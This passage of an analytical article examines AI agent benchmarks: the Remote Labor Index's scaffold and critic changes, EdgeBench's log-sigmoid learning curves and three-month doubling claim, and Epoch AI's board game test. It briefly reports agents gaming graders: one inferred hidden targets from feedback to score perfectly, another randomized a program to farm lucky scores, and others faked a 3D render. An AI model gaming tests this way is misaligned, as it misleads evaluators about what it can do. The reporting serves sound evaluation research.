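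Some of the increase came from the models themselves. CAIS tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the same scaffold and under nearly the same conditions, and Fable 5 completed 18 more projects. If the two models were equally good, a difference that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance.

Fable 5 was almost certainly better at this work, but a single large gain between two models is weak evidence about a growth rate. If the trend were exponential, another gain of the same proportion would follow after a similar time. If the next record is about 20%, no such gain had occurred by October.

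The gain was not as visible on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the benchmark's tasks in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% in Codex. When CAIS ran the two models in the same two products on the RLI, Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5.

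### What else changed between the tests

The agents in July also had much better working conditions than those in 2025.

| | 2025 tests | July 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Time limit | 1 hour by default in Scale AI's desktop scaffold | 24 hours |
| Software | Command line or a basic desktop, plus image, speech and video generators | Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs |
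| Hardware | Standard virtual machine | An A100 graphics processor where the project needs one |
| Scaffold | OpenHands, Scale AI's own, or the one built into the product | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with control of the screen and mouse |
| Checking | Left to the agent itself | A separate critic agent |

The leaderboard ranks all agents in one list. Its method notes still describe the 2025 scaffolds and the $30 limit, so a reader who sees only that page would not know that the top three agents worked under different conditions.

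The software matters because many RLI projects involve design, video or 3D models. The July desktop included Blender for 3D work, GIMP for images, Kdenlive for video and Audacity for sound. An agent can use these programs to work on a file and look at the result, much as a freelancer does. The graphics processor speeds up jobs such as rendering an animation, which might not have finished within an hour on an ordinary machine.

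Raising the spending limit probably had little effect by itself, because the agents in 2025 finished or stopped trying long before they reached it. Mazeika and colleagues spent an average of $2.34 on each deliverable that year, and no run reached $30. A higher limit would help only if something else made the agents keep working.

In July, one agent, the worker, did each project and a separate critic agent checked it. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's brief. The worker then revised its files until the critic accepted them or the budget ran out. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), worker agents tend to overrate their own output, and the critic improves results and makes extra spending worthwhile. CAIS did not publish the size of the improvement.

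The effect of adding a critic is probably large, since a critic should often catch the missing parts and unusable files that spoiled so many deliverables in 2025. Telling an agent to check its own work wasn't enough that year. Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to inspect its files in screenshots and still completed only five projects.

Fable 5's spending limit was three times that of the other models. CAIS says Fable 5 costs more per token, the unit of text by which AI companies charge, and that the limits were set so that few projects would reach them. If so, most of the extra money covered the higher price rather than more work. 新智元 nevertheless lists the unequal limits among the main factors behind Fable 5's score. The actual spending on each project would show which view is right, and CAIS says it plans to study the effect of cost more carefully.

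Higher spending also reduces the savings from each success. An agent that used Fable 5's full $150 budget on a project would cost three-quarters of the median freelancer's fee of $200. If it did so on all 240 projects, the bill would be $36,000 for 38 acceptable results, or almost $950 each, which is more than the average professional charged. Real spending was presumably far lower. Mazeika and colleagues measure the savings from AI as "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if AI does every job it can complete for less than the professional charged. But autoflation excludes money spent on failed attempts, and that omission matters more as budgets grow.

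The judging may have become less reliable even though the rules stayed the same. In 2025, the team could recheck every success by hand because the six agents had only 25 in total. The three July models had 73, and CAIS did not mention a new audit in its July update. Agents have also become better at making bad work look good. Mazeika told IT Brew that his team first noticed agents taking shortcuts on the RLI, such as faking a 3D render. CAIS has since built another benchmark, CheatBench, to measure such behavior.

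### Comparisons that keep the model fixed

The best way to measure a scaffold's effect is to run the same model in two scaffolds, as Mazeika and colleagues did with GPT-5. It completed four projects (1.7%) in the command-line scaffold and two (0.8%) in the desktop one. The choice of scaffold appears to have doubled the score.

Elo ratings are a better guide when successes are this few, and GPT-5's were nearly the same in both scaffolds, at 436.7 points in the command-line one and 431.6 in the desktop one. A gap of five points means that the command-line version should win 50.7% of comparisons between the two, so the two extra projects were probably luck.

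Settings and scaffolds also had small effects in other comparisons. GPT-5.2 completed five projects at its default setting and six at medium. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks in the Codex scaffold, 23.0% in Ale Claw and 21.1% in OpenClaw.

This is some evidence that the choice among ordinary scaffolds matters little. It doesn't show whether the scaffold mattered for the July results, because none of these comparisons added a critic, 24 hours of working time and a desktop with professional software together. In the 2025 comparison, agents did better with the command line. Agents at the time were bad at using a desktop, so better desktop software might not have helped them.

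### Are better scaffolds part of the progress?

CAIS can reasonably reply that scaffolds are part of AI progress. It chose Claude Code and Codex CLI because people use them for real work, and a client who receives a good floor plan doesn't care whether the improvement came from the model or the software around it. Testing with good scaffolds also gives a better measure of what AI could do in July 2026.

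The reply is weaker when the question is how fast AI is improving. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Blender were all available in October 2025, and the A100 was already an old chip. With the July setup, agents might have scored well above 2.5% at launch. In that case, part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% was AI progress that had already happened but that the 2025 test didn't measure. Scaffolds will get better and budgets may keep growing, but a one-time change such as adding a critic can't produce a new gain every three months.

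If CAIS kept the July conditions for its later tests, the slow rise from July to October is the only part of the record free of this problem, and also the part that looks least like a three-month doubling. But the period is short, and Fable 5's lead in July makes the rise look slower than the progress of most other models.

Rerunning an older model under the July conditions would separate the two effects. Sonnet 4.5 would be a good candidate because it came out just before the launch and runs in Claude Code. Manus is a poor one because it is a finished product with its own scaffold. Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects in 2025, and Fable 5 completed 38, an increase of 2.9 doublings in a little over eight months. The table shows how the rerun's result would change this estimate.

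| Projects Sonnet 4.5 completes in the rerun | Doublings due to better conditions | Doublings due to better models | Doubling time for models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.8 months |
| 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.3 months |
| 20 | 2 | 0.9 | 9 months |

Testing Fable 5 under the 2025 conditions would also help. A critic may help a strong model more than a weak one, because a strong model is better at carrying out corrections and, if the critic runs on the same model, at finding mistakes. In that case, the effects of better models and better conditions would multiply, and no single rerun could show how much each contributed.

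Generating new work with Sonnet 4.5 for all 240 projects would cost a modest $12,000 at most, at $50 per project. If three evaluators judged each project and each took 11.4 minutes, the average in 2025, they would need about 137 hours in total.

The numbers would again be small, so the difference between five successes and ten could be chance. Evaluators could learn more from the same work by comparing Sonnet 4.5's old and new deliverables side by side, as they do for the Elo ratings.

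## How EdgeBench measures learning during a task

EdgeBench, ByteDance's benchmark, is designed to measure how much an agent improves by using feedback during a task. It scores the agent's work many times during a run of at least 12 hours and gives the agent feedback on how it did. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, evaluators judge an agent's work only after the agent has finished.

The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change during the run, so anything the agent learns must be in its files and notes or in its context (the text the model can consider at one time). *EdgeBench* gives two reasons for testing learning during a task: training data lack much of the knowledge that practical work requires, and new tools and problems keep appearing after training ends.

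### The 134 tasks

EdgeBench has six task families. The last column gives the 12-hour average for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored highest of the five models that ByteDance tested on the whole benchmark.

| Family | Tasks | Released | Example | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | 4 | Find the source of groundwater pollution from a few wells | 48.5 |
| Software engineering | 36 | 12 | Rewrite the version-control program Git in another language | 67.4 |
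| Optimization | 19 | 15 | Plan the route of a forklift in a warehouse | 36.5 |
| Professional work | 19 | 4 | Write five equivalent exams for a college English course | 47.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | 8 | Fill gaps in a computer-checked proof of Carleson's theorem | 55.0 |
| Games | 8 | 8 | Write a program that runs a transport company in OpenTTD | 39.3 |

Experts in each field developed the tasks, more than 90% of them from scratch, which makes it less likely that a model saw a solution in training. Human experts took 57.2 hours per task on average, about twice the average for the Remote Labor Index, and 320 hours at most. But *EdgeBench* notes that the 57.2-hour average covers only the tasks for which ByteDance recorded human effort.

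Each task has its own scoring rule, and ByteDance converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. One task is scored on the speed of database searches, another on the number of theorems proved. An average of 50 therefore doesn't mean that an agent finished half the tasks or did half of an expert's work. A few tasks also don't distinguish between the models. All five scored 100 on building a stream-processing engine and zero on one of the physics simulations.

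ByteDance has released 51 of the tasks and the software for running them, so outside researchers can rerun all the games and most of the optimization tasks, but few of the science or professional ones. The released tasks are harder on average. Opus 4.8 scored 44.2 on them after 12 hours and 51.3 on the full set.

### What happens during a run

A run goes through the following steps:

1. The agent gets a workspace with instructions, starting files and local tests that it can run as often as it likes. The workspace contains none of the hidden test cases.
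2. When the agent submits its work, a server copies it into a separate judge environment, which has the hidden cases and the grading program.
3. The judge environment runs the tests and returns feedback, such as a score, the share of tests passed or an error message. The server then deletes that environment.
4. The agent revises its work and submits again. Limits on the number of submissions and waiting times between them discourage blind guessing.

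EdgeBench's software periodically copies the agent's workspace and scores it without showing the agent the result. These hidden checks record progress even if the agent works for hours without submitting anything. The software also prompts the agent to continue if it tries to quit early, and restarts it after a crash.

The learning curve shows the best score so far, so it never drops when an experiment makes the work worse. ByteDance planned three runs of each task, or 402 learning curves per model. Some runs failed because of network or server problems, so a few averages use only one or two runs.

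Feedback can also reveal the answers. While developing a task on fluid flow, ByteDance found that an agent had used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden targets from its reported errors. The agent then submitted a table of those targets and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best real physics model scored 0.165. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent made its program's behavior more random to get more chances at a lucky result. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484.

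ByteDance revised or removed the affected tasks. It now gives less detailed feedback where details could reveal the answers, and it tests randomized programs on several hidden seeds. It acknowledges that these measures can't stop every such attack. Some of the improvement on EdgeBench might therefore come from agents learning about the judge rather than the problem.

### Reconstructing a gravitational wave

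In one task, the agent has to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It must turn the raw signals from the two LIGO detectors into a cleaned waveform and a spectrogram (a picture of how the signal's frequency changes over time) for each detector. It must also work out how fast the two black holes were moving and how far apart they were as they spiraled together.

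A GPT-5.5 agent worked on this for 12 hours without internet access. It had to wait two minutes between submissions, and the software made a hidden check about every half hour. The agent submitted 224 times, and 27 of those submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Over the run the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, mostly in a few jumps:

- The first working version scored 42.8. Replacing a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency soon raised the score to 47.1.
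- Over the next few hours, the agent dealt with timing and frequency separately and centered its analysis on the moment of the merger. This brought the score to 52.3.
- Between the fourth and fifth hours, the feedback showed that the black holes' motion was the largest remaining weakness. The agent calibrated its physical model in 17 submissions, five of them useful, and the total reached 59.7.
- The agent then left that model alone and corrected the Hanford waveform, whose score doubled from about 47 to 95.

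The final score is a weighted average of five parts.

| Part | Weight | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford waveform | 15% | 95.0 |
| Livingston waveform | 15% | 57.1 |
| Hanford spectrogram | 20% | 42.7 |
| Livingston spectrogram | 20% | 44.7 |
| Speed and separation of the black holes | 30% | 89.0 |
| Total | 100% | 67.0 |

The agent clearly used the feedback to decide what to work on rather than guessing at random, but its results were uneven. The Hanford waveform scored 38 points higher than the other detector's, even though both detectors recorded the same event and a sound method for one should work nearly as well for the other. ByteDance concluded that much of the gain came from calibration and parameter search, and that these had not replaced a coherent end-to-end analysis of the signal.

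The agent's first working version, made before it had any feedback, already earned nearly two-thirds of the final 67.0 points. A high score on EdgeBench therefore reflects both a model's prior knowledge and what it learned during the run. This is why ByteDance compared learning speeds only on tasks where the models start out about equal.

### Scores after 2 to 12 hours

ByteDance published these averages for the full benchmark. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek.

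| Time | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 hours | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 hours | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

The models rank in the same order at every point in time. Opus 4.8 finished first even though it submitted less often than GPT-5.5. ByteDance found that the stronger agents made focused changes, kept a copy of their best version and went back to it when a change failed. Weaker agents often trusted their own local tests too much or changed several unrelated things at once.

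Some of the smaller gaps are unreliable because each model's average leaves out tasks where it has no valid result. In formal mathematics, Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 55.0 to 50.0, but GPT-5.5 has no valid result on three tasks where Opus 4.8 scored between 98 and 100. On the ten tasks where both have valid results, GPT-5.5 leads by 50.0 to 41.6.

All five models gain much less in the later hours. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours, but only 3.2 between the sixth and twelfth. One reason is that some tasks leave no room for improvement, since Opus 4.8 scored the maximum of 100 on ten of them. Progress within a run is therefore not exponential, but the claim of exponential growth is about progress from one model to the next.

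### The log-sigmoid curve

ByteDance's main finding is that the average score follows a simple formula:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time since the start of the run, and the other three quantities come from fitting the curve to the data.

- S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. It describes what the agent seems able to reach under the test's conditions and is not a hard limit.
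- t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling.
- β sets how suddenly the score rises. With a large β, most of the gain comes within a short range of times around t_mid, while a small β spreads it out.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of time, rather than of time itself, hence the name "log-sigmoid". Going from one hour to two is therefore as large a step along the time axis as going from six to twelve.

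The Opus 4.8 scores show how well the formula works. With a ceiling of 55, a halfway time of 0.82 hours (49 minutes) and β equal to 1, it gives the following values:

| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 39.0 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |

None of the values is off by more than 0.3 points. With these settings, another 12 hours of work would add about two points. All six scores come after the halfway time, so they cover only the upper part of the S-curve. On an ordinary time axis, this particular curve rises fastest at the start and then steadily slows, so it has no S-shape.

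### How much the close fit shows

For all five models, the curve's R² was at least 0.997. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. ByteDance calls the result a scaling law, by analogy with the formulas that predict how a model improves with more training data and computing power.

A high R² is weaker evidence than it appears. A best-so-far score can't fall, so any reasonable curve that rises and levels off will fit it fairly well. Averaging up to 402 runs also removes most of the irregularity in individual runs. According to *EdgeBench*, some runs improve steadily, some rise fast and then stall, and some are stuck for hours before a breakthrough. The points along the average also aren't independent measurements, because the score at seven hours includes everything gained in the first six.

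A high R² is easy to get, even with a curve that ByteDance rejects. ByteDance also tried a straight line in the logarithm of time, which adds the same number of points each time the hours double and never levels off, and found that it fitted by far the worst. Yet on the six published averages from 2 to 12 hours, the line's R² is 0.97 for Opus 4.8, 0.994 for GPT-5.5 and 0.999 for GLM-5.1. The GLM-5.1 scores are within 0.2 points of a line that gains about 4.5 points per doubling, with no sign of a ceiling. The line fails in the first two hours and can't be right forever, but that would be hard to tell from R² alone.

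Comparing the errors of several curves is more informative. The log-sigmoid fit only slightly better than the next-best curves, with an error of 0.390 compared with 0.398 to 0.404. ByteDance accepts that it can't tell from its data which S-shaped curve is right, and says it chose the log-sigmoid because of its theory of how agents make progress.

Forecasts are a better test of the formula, because a curve can fit old data well and still predict new data badly. ByteDance fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours and extended it to 12 hours. The later scores agreed well with the forecasts, except for GPT-5.4. ByteDance attributes the GPT-5.4 mismatch to server interruptions, which became more frequent for that model after about six hours.

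This success is real but modest, because scores changed little in the period being predicted. The five models gained between 2.0 and 4.5 points from the sixth hour to the twelfth, so a forecast of no further progress would have been wrong by less than five points for every model. ByteDance also ran some agents for more than 72 hours, which is a harder test, and reports that the same form of curve still fitted.

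### Why progress might follow this curve

ByteDance derives the formula by modeling a task as a network of many small parts, each worth some points. A part might be a test that a program passes or a lemma in a proof. The agent can use completed parts to complete others. For instance, a program is much easier to debug once it runs.

Let x be the share of the reachable points that the agent has already earned. The theory assumes that each remaining part becomes more likely to fall the more help it gets from completed parts. If this help spreads evenly through the network, the rate of progress depends on how much the agent has to build on, x, and how much is left to do, 1 − x:

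dx/du = β · x · (1 − x)

Here u is a measure of effective time. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. The solution is a logistic curve in u.

The second step is to explain why u should be the logarithm of ordinary time. Suppose each new level of difficulty takes three times as much searching as the one before, and the agent searches at a steady pace. If the first level takes one hour, the agent will finish the first four levels after 1, 4, 13 and 40 hours. The level it has reached therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of time. Replacing u with ln t in the equation gives ByteDance's formula.

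The derivation is mathematically sound, but it needs strong assumptions:

- The network has no serious bottlenecks.
- No single part is worth so many points that it makes the average jump.
- The search for harder parts grows by about the same factor at each level.
- Different tasks reach their halfway points at similar times and progress at similar speeds.

Some EdgeBench tasks clearly violate the first assumption. In one task on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agent gets no credit for the main results until it has also proved everything they depend on.

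The last assumption looks doubtful too. After two hours, Opus 4.8 had reached 97% of its 12-hour score on a task about redesigning a software-testing tool's reports, but only 15% on the groundwater pollution task. ByteDance acknowledges that an average of such different tasks can still look smooth and S-shaped, and that t_mid and β would then partly describe the mix of tasks instead of how the agent learns.

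A different theory predicts almost the same curve. In this theory, solving one part of a task doesn't help with the others. The parts vary in difficulty, and their difficulties follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm). An agent working through them would produce a "log-probit" curve, which is nearly impossible to tell apart from the log-sigmoid. ByteDance rejects this theory because it believes that progress builds on earlier progress. That may well be true, but it can't be established from the shape of the curve.

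### Learning or repeated luck

An agent that tries hundreds of times will sometimes improve its best score by luck. To test whether experience also helps, ByteDance ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, with 12 hours per task in each of two conditions. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted.

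The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of six fresh starts reached 36.1. Both conditions used the same total time, so luck across repeated attempts can't explain the 6.9-point difference. This comparison is better evidence of cumulative progress than the log-sigmoid fit, though it covers only one model and an eighth of the tasks.

The difference may not all come from learning in the usual sense, because each fresh start also discarded unfinished work. An agent that needs three hours to write a large program will never finish it in two-hour attempts, however much it remembers from earlier ones. The continuous agent benefited both from what it had learned and from not having to write the same code six times.

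Another ByteDance experiment tested the Ralph loop, which starts a new session at least every two hours with an empty context but the same workspace. The new session reads a progress file containing notes and the judge's feedback. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 in the standard continuous setup, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 in the standard setup. The differences are small and vary between tasks. But clearing the context did not visibly lower average scores, so files and notes may preserve most of what an agent needs from earlier hours.

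Starting over worked better than building on earlier attempts in one comparison on shorter tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Without test results, the models solved an average of 72.3% of the tasks when they made independent attempts and chose the best answer themselves, and 69.3% when they built on earlier attempts.

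With test results as feedback, independent attempts lead by 82.0% to 76.9% on pass@1, which normally counts a single answer, but attempts that build on each other lead by 87.1% to 82.0% on pass@5, which counts a success in any of five attempts. Independent attempts score the same on both measures, so their figure seems to count the best of five in both cases. Pass@5 is therefore the fairer comparison, and it is also closer to EdgeBench's best-so-far score. Wang and colleagues' results then agree with ByteDance's: building on earlier attempts helps if the agent gets reliable feedback, and can hurt if it has to rely on its own judgment.

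### Longer context and better scaffolds

ByteDance also tested whether agents score higher when the model's context window can hold more of the run. It ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. The longer context raised the average score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12 hours.

The gap was already there after two hours and then shrank slightly. It should have grown during the run if the main benefit of a long context were remembering lessons from many hours earlier. More likely, a long context helps with the immediate work, for example by letting the agent read more code and documentation at once.

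The scaffold also affects scores. Wang and colleagues tested agents on EdgeBench's games and let them revise their own prompts, tools and memory for each game as they played. These agents scored 11% higher than agents that spent the same budget improving their play in a fixed scaffold.

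## The three-month doubling of learning speed in EdgeBench

The three-month doubling in EdgeBench refers to learning speed, the average number of points an agent gains in its first two hours on a fixed set of 18 tasks. ByteDance measured the doubling by comparing this gain across models released at different dates.

### How ByteDance obtained the trend

To separate learning from prior knowledge, ByteDance chose tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.87 ± 0.97 points out of 100 on average. If two agents both start near 7 and one reaches 15 while the other reaches 30, a head start is unlikely to explain the difference.

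*EdgeBench* compares models released between September 2025 and May 2026. ByteDance chose this starting date because it believes leading systems first became capable of long unsupervised runs around then. Each model attempted each task three times, with OpenAI's models running in Codex and all the others in Claude Code.

For each release date, ByteDance picked out the two fastest learners so far. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their gains:

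ln G(t) = a + b·t

Here G is the two-hour gain, t is the release date, and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. Using two models per date makes the line less dependent on one lucky result. The fit excludes models that never reached the top two, so the line describes the frontier rather than a typical new model.

ByteDance's chart has a 95% confidence band around the line. Such a band reflects how widely the chosen models scatter around the line. It doesn't cover the uncertainty from choosing these 18 tasks or a two-hour cutoff.

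### An eightfold rise in 221 days

Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, doubling about every 74 days, or 2.4 months. With a doubling time of three months, it would have risen only 5.4-fold.

The two figures differ mainly because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the first and last data points. If GPT-5-Codex was 18% below the line and GPT-5.5 was 22% above it, that would explain the whole difference. The line is also fitted to second-place models and releases from May, which would flatten it if they did no better than GPT-5.5. Rounding may contribute too, since ByteDance describes both the eightfold rise and the three months as approximate. The three-month figure is the better summary because it draws on all the leading models.

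Both figures are sensitive to the small gains at the start of the period. Suppose GPT-5-Codex gained 3 points and GPT-5.5 gained 24 (invented numbers with the right ratio). If the true gain for GPT-5-Codex were 2 or 4 points, the rise would be twelvefold or sixfold, and the doubling time 62 or 85 days. Comparing the final scores instead, which would be about 10 and 31, gives only about a threefold rise and a doubling time of 4.4 months. Subtracting the starting score makes sense for a measure of learning, but it leaves a small number in the denominator.

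The choice of starting date has a similar effect. An ability that has just appeared is close to zero, so even modest progress multiplies it several times.

Eight months is also a short period for distinguishing an exponential from other curves. If learning speed rose eightfold, it would be 2.8 times its starting value at the halfway point under exponential growth and 4.5 times under linear growth. ByteDance reports that an exponential fits the leading models well. It compared several curves for progress within a run, but it doesn't report how well a straight line or an S-curve would fit the rise in learning speed.

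The 100-point scale also limits how long the doubling can last. In the invented example, two more doublings would take the gain from 24 to 96 points, but an agent that starts at 7 can gain at most 93.

### Choosing tasks by their starting score

Two agents with equal first scores may not have equal knowledge. Many tasks give almost no credit until the main parts work, so one agent may score near zero with an empty template and another with a nearly finished program that has one fatal bug. The second agent will gain much more in the next hour because it only has to fix that bug, even if it learns no faster than the first.

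Prior knowledge can also improve results after the first attempt. ByteDance attributed many of GPT-5.5's early gains in reconstructing the gravitational wave to standard signal processing, such as filtering the data and cropping it around the event. GPT-5.5 almost certainly knew these methods from training, but feedback helped it decide where to apply them, so the gains came from both prior knowledge and learning.

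Luck could also bias the selection of tasks. Newer models usually start higher, so the tasks on which they start level with older ones will include some where their first attempts were unlucky. Their scores on those tasks would rise later even if they learned nothing, and the rise would count as learning. This bias arises only if ByteDance used the same runs to choose the tasks and measure the gains, and averaging three runs would reduce it.

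The full benchmark avoids this selection, and its scores rose much less. GPT-5.4 averaged 29.7 points at two hours, and Opus 4.8, released 84 days later, averaged 39.0. At that pace, the two-hour score would take seven months to double.

However, those are total scores, not gains. The table shows how the doubling time would change if both models had started from the same score.

| Assumed starting score | GPT-5.4's gain | Opus 4.8's gain | Doubling time |
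|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 39.0 | 7.0 months |
| 10 | 19.7 | 29.0 | 4.9 months |
| 20 | 9.7 | 19.0 | 2.8 months |

The scores on all 134 tasks therefore fit a three-month doubling only if both models started at about 19. Opus 4.8 probably started higher than GPT-5.4, since ByteDance did not select these tasks for equal starting scores. In that case, Opus 4.8's gain was smaller than the table shows and the doubling time was longer.

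### Why two hours matters

The later part of the runs offers another check, because gains after the second hour don't depend on the first attempt. On the full benchmark, the five models gained these amounts between the second and twelfth hours:

| Model | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.7 |

GLM-5.1 was nearly 11 points behind GPT-5.5 after two hours, but it gained almost as much from then on. This later gain rose by 28% between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8. At that pace, it would double in nearly eight months. The comparison somewhat disadvantages both the stronger models, which had less left to gain, and GPT-5.4, whose runs had more server interruptions after six hours. Still, most of the difference between these models arises in the first two hours, the period ByteDance's measure covers.

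An invented example shows how much the time limit can affect a trend. Suppose every model follows ByteDance's log-sigmoid curve from zero toward the same ceiling of 60 points, with β equal to 1. Each new model is twice as fast as its predecessor, reaching half the ceiling in half the time.

| Hours to reach half the ceiling | 38 | 19 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 30 minutes | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
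| Score after 2 hours | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 17.8 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| Score after 12 hours | 14.4 | 23.2 | 33.5 | 43.0 | 50.1 | 54.6 |

The last model learns 32 times as fast as the first. Its score is 23 times as high after 30 minutes, 13 times as high after two hours and less than four times as high after 12 hours. If a new model came out every three months, the two-hour score would at first double in 3.2 months, and the rise would look exponential. By the last step, the doubling time would be 6.6 months, even though learning speed kept growing at the same rate.

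A future flattening of ByteDance's trend would therefore not show that learning had slowed. Doubling the points gained in two hours is also different from doubling the speed of learning, because a model could double its two-hour gain by having a ceiling twice as high, without getting there any sooner. The heading "AI learns from environments roughly twice as fast every three months" on the *EdgeBench* project page blurs this distinction.

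Progress on the full benchmark looks much faster when measured by time than by score. Opus 4.8 matched GPT-5.4's 12-hour score in just over two hours, making it nearly six times as fast by this measure, but its score at two hours was only 31% higher than GPT-5.4's at the same point. The ratio depends on the target score, because GPT-5.4 was improving slowly by the end and would have reached a lower score much sooner. Some of the speed may also come from faster servers, since EdgeBench measures elapsed time rather than the amount of text a model produces.

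### Differences between scaffolds

GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5 both ran in Codex, so the eightfold rise between them isn't due to a difference between two companies' scaffolds. If the full trend line includes models from several companies, the effect of the scaffold is harder to separate from gains in the models, because Claude Code may suit GLM-5.1 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro less well than it suits Anthropic's own models.

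A scaffold can also help an older model more than a newer one. On 14 tasks, ByteDance tried a goal mode in which the agent sets a goal at the start and marks it complete only after checking the result. Over 12 hours, this raised GPT-5.4's average from 26.1 to 31.8 but GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1, which narrowed the gap between them by nearly a third. More than 80% of GPT-5.4's improvement came from two tasks, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the result shows that a different setup might have given a different trend.

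### Learning more from each submission

ByteDance checked whether the trend arose because newer agents submit more often. On the 18 tasks, newer OpenAI models submitted more often than their predecessors, but newer models from other developers did not. Later models did turn a larger share of their submissions into new best scores. ByteDance concluded that the trend reflects more effective learning from each interaction.

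For the OpenAI models, this is good evidence against luck. If an agent's submissions were unrelated random attempts, the expected number of new best scores among n submissions would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This comes to about 2.9 for 10 submissions and 5.2 for 100, so the share of successful submissions would fall from 29% to 5%. An agent that makes more submissions and succeeds with a larger share of them must be doing something better than guessing.

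The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of learning, because a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Over 12 hours on the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of the five models but finished well behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

ByteDance tested learning more directly by comparing continuous runs with fresh starts, but it did so only with Opus 4.8, so the results don't show whether the benefit of experience has grown across model generations.

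### A board game that agents failed to learn

Epoch AI tested for learning in a different way and at first found almost none. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) came out on July 1, a day before EdgeBench. It introduced EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based wilderness exploration game. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and because it needs little spatial reasoning.

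Agents played the first five in-game days 10 or 30 times. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play them once. Agents had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes. Only the last 20% of playthroughs counted, so agents could use the rest for practice.

Epoch AI charted GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 playthroughs. All three models' scores stayed roughly flat and far below an expert player's 20 of 21 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they played better from the start. Epoch AI saw no sign that the ability to learn during the test had improved over the past year, a period that includes all of ByteDance's trend, though it called its estimates noisy.

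The agents' main weakness was managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none remain. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, while random play lasts about five. The agents also tried few of the possible decks, even though the maximum score with the best deck might be twice that with the worst. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

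A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Agents therefore had trouble applying good strategies as well as discovering them, although a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

These results don't contradict ByteDance's as directly as they seem to. On EdgeBench, an agent usually keeps improving the same program or document, and it can get feedback hundreds of times. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts from the beginning, and only the agent's notes and summaries carry over. An agent could be good at repairing its work after an error message but bad at working out a general strategy from ten long games.

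EdgeBench's own text adventures fit this explanation. Agents play these games by typing commands instead of writing a program to play them. After 12 hours, the average scores over three such games were 32.2 for Opus 4.8, 30.1 for GLM-5.1, and 29.7 for GPT-5.4. On the full benchmark, Opus 4.8 led the other two by 12 to 14 points. GPT-5.5 scored a much higher 44.0 on the three games, so not all newer models fell short there.

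### Better learning in later models

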